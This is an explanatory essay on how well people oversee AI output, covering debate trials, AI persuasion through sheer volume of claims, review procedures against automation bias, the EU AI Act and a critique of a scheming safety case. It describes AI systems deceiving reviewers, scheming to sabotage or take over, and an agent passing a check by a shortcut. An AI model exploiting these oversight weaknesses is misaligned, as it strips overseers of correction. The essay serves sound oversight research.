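Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in 2018, is the best-known proposal for a better procedure. Two copies of an AI argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. The judge doesn't need to know the subject if each debater can point out the other's errors, and the hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose.

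Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In the standard version, they assign the AI a side so that it argues for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it chooses. Most real reviewing is closer to open consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

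Standard consultancy is a much easier baseline for debate to beat than open consultancy. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 percent when the researchers assign its side, but scores as well as the AI does when the AI chooses its own side, as in open consultancy.

Two recent trials with human judges used assigned sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic, which is why the initial scores are so low.

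| Claims about | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61% | 60% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate helped in both trials, and consultancy did not. In the COVID-19 trial, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when a lone consultant argued for a wrong one. Judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 75 percent of the time when the consultant argued for it. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they were right, but they still often misled judges when they were wrong.

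Carro and colleagues found that people's judgments after a debate were more often right when they were confident. Overall, 61 percent of the judgments were right, compared with 75 percent of those in which people were at least 85 percent confident. These confident judgments made up just over a quarter of the total. Someone deciding which judgments to send for a further check could start with the less confident ones, although a quarter of the confident ones were also wrong.

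Earlier trials suggest that how well debate works depends on what the debaters know. In Carro and colleagues' summary of that work, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text when the debaters couldn't give them full access to it. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. The story questions of 2022 were similar, in that a quotation gave people something definite to check.

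Neither of the recent trials shows that people do better by judging debates than by trusting a good model. When people judged debates on science and technology questions between copies of a strong model, they picked the right statement 58 percent of the time individually and 65 percent by weighted vote. Five commercial models given the same questions picked it 85 to 93 percent of the time before reading any debate, so people would have done far better by copying the answer of any of the five.

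Supporters of debate can reply that it is meant to catch systems that we can't trust, and that a system with a reason to deceive resembles the assigned consultant more than the open one. This is a fair defence of the trials as tests of resistance to deception, but a hospital couldn't learn from them whether debate would improve the review of a system that is usually right and honest. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which any scalable oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a leading model.

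Their own preliminary experiment came fairly close to such a trial, though with an older and weaker model. In the experiment, 192 people each discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5, which got three of the four (75 percent) right when asked directly. People who only talked with the model scored 69 percent. Those who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73 percent, no better than the model alone, but they did do better on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that need an overseer. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

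Recchia and colleagues examined transcripts of 72 cases in which participants overcame the model's wrong answer. In 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. A stronger model that defended a wrong answer consistently would give them fewer clues. Engels and colleagues, cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), compared oversight procedures in four games. Debate succeeded most often at a fixed gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, but every procedure succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

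### Persuasion without awe

An AI system can also win over a reviewer who isn't in awe of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' opinions in almost 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who could prepare in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 percentage points on average, and the debaters by about 6 points less. When debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said, the gap narrowed to 4 points. The gap closed when the researchers also made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person.

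The number of claims seems to have made the difference. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

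Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders after accounting for the number of claims. This suggests that the threat is largely separate from awe of the AI. Telling a physician the system's true error rate could correct an exaggerated idea of its ability, but it would not help her find the two or three false claims among 37 supporting a diagnosis.

However, the participants were giving opinions in a chat, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. A reviewer can read at her own pace and look things up, although the law and surgery questions show that this does not guarantee she will catch errors. The AI's persuasive effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, but that would be too late for a reviewer who has to decide within the hour.

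### AI mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics should be the best case for reviewers, since following a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had to review more AI results than ever before. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

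Less than 24 hours later the company withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error, such as a plus instead of a minus. A mathematician can recognise a wrong sign once someone points to it, even in a proof she could never have found. Noticing it on her own is harder because she has to read that line closely, and she might not do so if she assumes that a model able to solve open problems would never get a sign wrong. Kasparov made much the same assumption when he decided that Deep Blue could not have overlooked a series of checks.

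Three manuscripts were withdrawn in a day, but that does not give an error rate for the other 719, because any errors in them could take months to surface. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Acceptance of the remaining papers, roughly 400, depended on their readers' judgment.

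On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked the proof, but five outside experts also reviewed it and accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but someone who knows the physics has to decide whether those definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind.

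In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human research on which the proof rests. No proof checker could have raised that objection. The criticism is also slight evidence that an astonishing result does not silence its reviewers. But these reviewers were five leading specialists who could confer with one another, and are not typical of people who review AI output for a living.

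Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, needed the least human judgment. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after finding it with the company's AI, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without sleep. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version with his own computer checks.

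People still had to check that the statement at the end of the code was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no hidden assumptions. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to write down, and Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, so a mathematician can do both checks without understanding how the proof works. Her opinion of Claude matters very little here, because Lean applies the same rules to every line, whoever wrote it.

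## Which review procedures protect the reviewer's judgment?

Most work that needs review has no automatic checker like Lean. No program can certify a tumour diagnosis, so a person has to judge it, and the hospital can only arrange the review to help her judge as well as possible. The best arrangement depends on how the reviewer is likely to fail. Writing down her own answer before seeing the AI's may protect a reviewer who defers to it, but it won't help one who has stopped trying. Few experiments on these remedies have varied how capable the system seemed, so most of the evidence concerns overreliance in general, not awe of a superhuman system.

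### Judging before seeing the answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they follow an AI. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people rated the most effective designs lowest. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other studies, some of which also found that decisions took longer.

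Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can also make reviewers too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. If the system is usually right, a reviewer who sticks to her first answer will lower accuracy, as in the example of 1,000 items.

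Answering before seeing the AI's answer does not guarantee independent judgment either. The students in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment answered first, but usually changed their answers when a robot disagreed with them at random. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) lists judging first among the methods that researchers still need to test on tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour.

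The reviewer's first answer is still worth recording. It can also trigger a second opinion automatically whenever it differs from the system's answer, so that neither her stubbornness nor her deference decides the case. Giving a first answer takes more of her time, because she has to work through the whole case herself.

### Hiding who produced the answer

If a system's reputation sways reviewers, an organisation could hide the system's identity from them. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), a field experiment on scientific peer review, Huber and colleagues sent researchers the same finance paper, written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Reviewers recommended rejection 23 percent of the time when they saw only the laureate's name, 48 percent when they saw no name, and 65 percent when they saw only the junior author's name. Nobody knows which verdict the paper deserved,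 so the experiment doesn't show that anonymous review was more accurate.

The study of Greek teachers provides the closest evidence on AI. Hiding the AI label might have led the teachers to correct harsh marks slightly more, but most of the problem would have remained, because they also corrected a colleague's harsh marks only about halfway.

Hiding the source also takes away useful information. A reviewer who doesn't know that an answer comes from a system with an excellent record will overrule it too often. An organisation could avoid this by hiding the source while the reviewer looks for errors, then revealing it, along with the system's measured error rate, before anyone makes the final decision. There appears to be no test of this sequence with AI output.

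### Asking why the answer might be wrong

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to write down reasons for or against their chosen answers to general-knowledge questions. Only writing a reason against the answer made people's confidence match their accuracy more closely. A reviewer could also write down reasons against a system's answer, but the study's participants were questioning their own answers, and it may be harder to think of objections when the answer comes from a more knowledgeable system.

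Researchers have more often had the AI supply the alternatives. Shi and colleagues showed people a model's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. When the model's top answer was wrong but another of the three was right, only 11 percent of those who picked from the list chose the right answer on questions about whether an AI was lying, and 16 percent on questions about emotional intelligence in conversations. Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment was more encouraging, since people who read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong. On present evidence, asking for objections takes little effort and may help, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it.

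### Verdicts, reasons and evidence

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) suggests that asking an AI system to explain itself can make reviewers less careful. The researchers had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with written reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendations than those working alone, especially when it recommended rejection.

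Two versions of the paper differ on how this affected the quality of decisions. According to the 2025 abstract, both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone, and adding written reasons to the verdicts brought no further improvement. In a later version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), bare verdicts improved decisions but verdicts with reasons did not. Evaluators who saw the reasons were more likely to reject ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, people given reasons complied more than people given bare verdicts but were no more accurate. The panel's judgment is only a proxy for the right decision, because nobody yet knows which innovations would have succeeded.

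Other experiments also found that explanations can fail to improve people's judgment. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of varying persuasiveness made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with a prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good when primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images.

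Giving reviewers evidence without a verdict has worked better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of this output. The researchers focused on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident. It was right on only 60.5 percent of these, fewer than people got right without help.

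Showing reviewers search results with selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy, from about 69 to 73 percent. Showing the full analysis with a verdict helped more when the AI was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong. A debate between two opposing analyses did neither.

Jain and colleagues studied only fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested other kinds of help on subjects ranging from long stories to deception. Shi and colleagues tested help on 3,957 questions in eight sets. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

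| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 (could be chance) |
| Full analysis with a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | about +15 | clearly lower |
| Two likely answers with reasons (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 (could be chance) |
| Three likely answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
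| Task split into smaller questions (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The last column matters most for oversight. Shi and colleagues' groups of three raters corrected 36.7 percent of one model's errors without help, but only 20.6 percent when they were shown three candidate answers. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, so a manager who looked only at the total would have missed the drop. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused it. On some factual questions, for instance, the assistant worked without web search while the comparison model had it.

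There are also reasons to doubt that showing evidence will keep working. The comparison included nine kinds of help, so one result as strong as Jain and colleagues' (p = 0.023) could be luck. If none of the nine worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in five. A follow-up with 264 people again found good results with quotations, but it had no unaided group working at the same time.

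The fact-checkers improved with practice. Between the first and last rounds, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences. In the last round, quotations no longer made a reliable difference to accuracy, and the full analysis with verdict and confidence lowered it. A hospital that tests a review screen on new staff should therefore test it again once they have experience.

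### Questions a reviewer can settle

A reviewer who doubts she can add anything may try harder if she is asked a question she can answer. She may be unable to judge whether a tumour diagnosis is right, but she can check whether the biopsy report contains the sentence the system quotes, or whether any test result contradicts the diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues tested a version of this in which a model split each task into smaller questions and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. Final accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that needed a web search and by 25 points on long stories. But on the stories, the model passed only 0.5 percent of the smaller questions to people, so their answers can hardly explain the gain. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. The samples were also small, with only 122 items in the whole comparison.

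The method failed on deception, where Xu and colleagues report 0 percent on all three sets of questions. For a conversation about gardening, the model wrote smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. In Shi and colleagues' later experiment, the model filled in answers to 96 percent of the smaller questions on one set, so people were mostly approving its work. Someone other than the system under review should therefore choose the questions, and the reviewer should answer them before she sees the system's answers.

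Passi and Singh (2026) describe a good question of this kind in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. In the computational biology laboratory they observed, an AI agent had to label when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when in the air. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. He could see in seconds whether this was so, without reading the agent's code.

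The plot couldn't rule out every error. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. Answering a narrow question reveals only the errors it covers, so a reviewer also needs some time to look for problems nobody thought to ask about.

### Staying alert when errors are rare

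Reviewers find it hard to keep looking for something they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

More reliable AI can also make it harder and more expensive to motivate the people who oversee it, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a careful check takes $20 worth of a reviewer's effort and finds 60 percent of errors, and she earns a bonus only when she catches one. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, she needs a bonus of about $670 to make checking worthwhile, and she will earn it about once every 33 cases. If only 0.5 percent are wrong, she needs about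 $6,700 and will earn it about once every 333 cases. A bonus that large would also tempt her to object to every output.

An organisation can give a reviewer faster feedback by mixing outputs that it knows to be wrong with the real ones, then telling her soon afterwards whether she caught them. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep performing well when targets became rare again and feedback stopped. Several other attempts to change their behaviour had failed. When targets were rare, people had mainly become too ready to say that nothing was there, without becoming less able to see them. Planted errors should therefore restore a reviewer's readiness to object and also cause more false alarms, but they won't teach her to recognise errors that she lacks the ability to detect.

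Nobody seems to have tested planted errors on reviewers who think a system is superhuman. They might work especially well with these reviewers, because each planted error shows them that an output in the system's usual polished style can be wrong. But reviewers might also learn to recognize the planted errors and check everything else less carefully. Planted errors should therefore resemble the system's real ones, and the best source is a record of mistakes the system has already made.

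The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, holding professional pilots accountable made no reliable difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were more careful to begin with.

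Accountability can also create pressure that makes people perform worse. Judging by DeCaro and colleagues' experiments, asking reviewers to show how they checked an output should be safer than ranking their verdicts against the system's.

### Practice, pauses and permission to object

The usual advice for preventing choking is to practise under pressure. Low and colleagues pooled 14 studies from sport and policing in *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (2021) and found a benefit of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Shooting and throwing are very different from checking a diagnosis, though, and none of the studies involved reviewers of AI. For work that strains memory, plain practice may matter more, as it did in Beilock's arithmetic experiments. A hospital could combine the two by having its physicians rehearse the checking steps until they are routine, then holding some timed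 sessions while a senior colleague watches.

Reviewers who panic need an easy way to stop. If a physician can send a case to a pathologist with one click, without having to justify it, she has less reason to sign off in a hurry. No experiment appears to have measured whether such a button prevents panicked decisions about AI output. Extra time alone may not be enough, since Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people spent did not consistently make them more accurate. A pause should bring in something new, such as another test or a second person.

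People won't use even an easy option if they expect trouble for it. The best-documented attempt to change this comes from aviation. In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was running low but did not warn him forcefully enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. United and other airlines later introduced what became crew resource management, which trains junior crew to state concerns directly and captains to invite them.

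Deference in the cockpit was a widespread problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents involving crew errors from 1978 to 1990 and found that in 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge another's mistakes. The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. First officers may have been slower to correct captains than captains were to correct them, but captains may also have taken over the most difficult flights.

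O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of the training in *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008) and found large effects on crews' attitudes and behaviour and a smaller one on their knowledge. It is harder to show whether the training has prevented accidents, because crashes are rare and aircraft, warning systems and procedures improved over the same period.

A first officer is in a similar position to an overseer. She knows that the captain is more experienced and usually right, and her objection only has to make someone look again. But a captain can punish her for speaking up, while an AI system normally can't punish its overseer. A physician overseeing such a system has more to fear from a manager who bought it and resents delays. Objections should go to another person or an independent test, because the system may produce a fluent reply that talks the overseer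 out of a sound point.

Formal authority matters too. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an AI agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun, inspect its records or contest its output, and that they give those people time to do so. They base these recommendations on fieldwork and interviews, and did not test whether they reduce errors. Gaube and colleagues add a role for developers, who can watch for patterns across many reports and retrain or redesign the system, while a radiologist corrects a single report. Without developers in this role, a reviewer may keep correcting the same error and conclude that objecting changes nothing.

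### When to stop relying on judgment

An organisation can also use planted errors to detect when human review has stopped working. Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors. Their true catch rate is plausibly between 45 and 74 percent, and it may be lower for real errors if those are subtler. If the same people also reject about 60 percent of correct outputs, they can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and their review adds delay without improving safety. More encouragement is unlikely to help, so the organisation needs better-qualified reviewers, output in a form that a computer can check, or a different way of doing the task. It also needs one of these changes if the system might have reasons to mislead its reviewers.

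Software can do part of the checking for much ordinary work. It can recompute a drug dose from the patient's weight, run tests on a program, or confirm that a quotation appears word for word in its source. Jain and colleagues could guarantee that the quotations they showed came from the web pages, so people only had to judge whether the passages were reliable and relevant.

A mechanical check can still pass bad work if it tests the wrong thing. In one task at the laboratory Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used only one fly. That fly happened to be typical, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". If the laboratory had required a separate average for every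 fly, a simple program could have recalculated each one and exposed the shortcut.

The researchers found the shortcut by auditing, one of three kinds of oversight that Passi and Singh distinguish. Auditing means reconstructing afterwards what an agent did, which can be laborious. In a study Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, more than 7,000 words in total, to work out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. Monitoring means watching the agent while it works, when the overseer can still stop it but has even less time to read. Steering means setting limits beforehand, such as which files the agent may open and which actions need approval.

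Steering requires the least nerve from a reviewer, because a limit enforced by software holds however much she admires the system, but someone still has to foresee what to forbid. Ryo's group also found that detailed instructions could reveal so much of the method that the agent's success was weak evidence of its competence.

### A worked procedure for a cancer diagnosis

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to diagnose tumours and propose treatment, and a wrong answer could lead to needless surgery or a missed cancer. The hospital could review each case as follows.

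1. **Set limits.** The system can read the patient's record but can't change it or order treatment. It must link every claim to a line in the record and show every dose as a calculation.
2. **Run the mechanical checks.** Software confirms the quotations, recalculates the doses and looks for dangerous drug combinations. It returns any case that fails.
3. **Have the physician judge first.** She reads the record and writes down her diagnosis, her confidence and the strongest reason she might be wrong. She also answers a short list of questions that the hospital's specialists have chosen.
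4. **Show evidence, then the verdict.** She sees the lines of the record that the system relied on and may revise her answer. Only then does she see its diagnosis, without a persuasive explanation.
5. **Refer disagreements automatically.** If either of her answers differs from the system's, a pathologist receives both diagnoses without learning which came from the machine. The physician can also refer a case on which they agree. No irreversible treatment starts until the pathologist has decided.
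6. **Plant errors.** About one case in twenty is an invented patient with a known mistake in the diagnosis. The physician learns the answer the same day, and the software removes the case before it reaches anyone's care.
7. **Protect objections.** Managers see catch rates and false alarms for the whole department. They do not penalise a physician for an objection that turns out to be wrong.

The third step is meant to limit deference, and the planted errors and short questions are meant to keep reviewers making an effort. Because referral is automatic, a physician who feels overwhelmed doesn't have to win an argument with the system or decide alone under pressure.

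The procedure takes a lot of staff time. In a made-up example, a hospital has 100 real cases a week, and the system gets 10 of them wrong. The mechanical checks catch 2 of these. The physicians spend 15 minutes on each of the other 98 cases and disagree with 5 of the 8 remaining wrong diagnoses and 25 of the 90 right ones. The pathologist settles these 30 cases correctly in ten minutes each. In total, the hospital spends nearly 30 hours to catch 7 errors, or a little over four hours per error, and misses the other 3. A hospital could replace these numbers with its own after a few weeks.

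Most of that time goes on the physicians' own reading. The hospital could reduce it by having them read only the cases where the system's confidence is low, an approach Jain and colleagues tested. Using the AI's verdicts where its confidence was high and people's verdicts on the rest raised accuracy from 87.7 percent for the AI alone to 89.3 percent, and to 91.3 percent when people also saw quotations, though practice may explain part of the second gain. But physicians would then not see the errors the system made with high confidence. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If the hospital uses this approach, it should still have physicians read a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

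Nobody has tested these steps together, and they could interfere with one another. For example, physicians who know about the planted errors might object too often and overwhelm the pathologist. The hospital could test for this by randomly assigning cases to this procedure or its usual sign-off, with the same planted errors in both, and comparing errors caught, false alarms and hours spent. It should repeat the comparison after several months, when the physicians have had more practice and looking for planted errors is no longer new to them.

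## Do laws and safety plans allow for this weakness?

The European Union's AI Act does not oblige a hospital to plant errors or to count how many its physicians catch. It does require that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, and it names automation bias as a danger. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The company that supplies the system, called the provider, must design it so that overseers at the organisation using it, called the deployer, can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

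- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

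A second person helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 40 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16 percent, but if both trust the system, they could both confirm as many as 40 percent. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes research on London police who oversaw live facial recognition. The officers judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. A second officer who trusted the system as much would catch few of the first officer's mistakes. The law can also excuse police, among others, from the second check.

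### When the duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. The first were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where those product rules protect people equally well, and it may then limit requirements such as Article 14 for those products.

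Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that buys a diagnostic system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. The same regulation softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now help their staff develop AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

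### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Experiments suggest that being aware of the bias helps only a little. In the cockpit research, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that the bias persisted even when people were explicitly told to verify the system's output. The Greek teachers distrusted AI grading but still left its harsh marks too low.

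A warning may also make a reviewer object more often without making her objections more accurate. Suppose 17 of 100 diagnoses are wrong, and she rejects 10 at random because she can't tell which are wrong. If a warning leads her to reject 20 at random, she catches about three errors on average instead of two, but she also rejects about 17 correct diagnoses instead of eight.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. The Act doesn't mention the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, so providers may have an incentive to push overseers towards rejecting the AI's output too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this mistake because it leaves the decision with a person.

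They also offer the best defence of the rule. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and awareness is only one of the things it lists. They argue that if awareness isn't enough, providers and deployers must take further measures that research supports. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A defender could add that one law for hospitals, employers and border posts can't prescribe how each review should work, so it makes sense to leave those details to technical standards.

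This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it would be hard to enforce. The provider has to make overseers aware of automation bias, while the deployer controls their workload and training, which also affect the bias. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, so a court would probably rely on experts who examined records such as how long overseers spent on each case.

Sometimes nobody can say for certain that the overseer was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80 percent, but an overseer might still judge the selection fair. If she accepts it, an investigator can't call that automation bias without first deciding what counts as fair.

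The Act also has an exception that assumes human review works. A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk if, among other conditions, the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Article 14 then doesn't apply, so the provider can rely on human review to avoid the duty to make that review effective.

### How safety cases count on human review

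AI developers also rely on human review in their safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case meant to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

The argument starts from the claim that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. To do either, an AI under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans and to understand its own circumstances, an ability called situational awareness. Google DeepMind tested the model for both abilities and concluded that it lacked the capability it would need.

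Those tests measured the model but not the people watching it. If reviewers miss more than is assumed in the argument, a model much worse at stealth could cause harm, and its poor results on the stealth tests would no longer show that it was safe.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that it did not adequately specify what oversight would involve in practice. They could not tell which teams would use the model, for what, or who would check its work. They found a short paragraph of reasoning, but no worked examples or data, to support the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm.

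They also doubted the comparison with employees. AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and together they may produce more than people can read. The reviewers listed automation bias among the predictable ways human oversight fails, along with alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's output.

They cited two accidents to show that severe harm does not require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single harmful change got through ordinary controls. Neither accident involved a schemer, who would also have to know which change to make and might need several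 attempts. But the accidents are good evidence against the claim that ordinary oversight reliably prevents severe harm.

The review has limits. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, with little contact with Google DeepMind, and they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research, though they praised it for being unusually explicit about its reasoning. They did not measure any reviewer's performance, so their point about automation bias identifies a gap in the argument but not its size.

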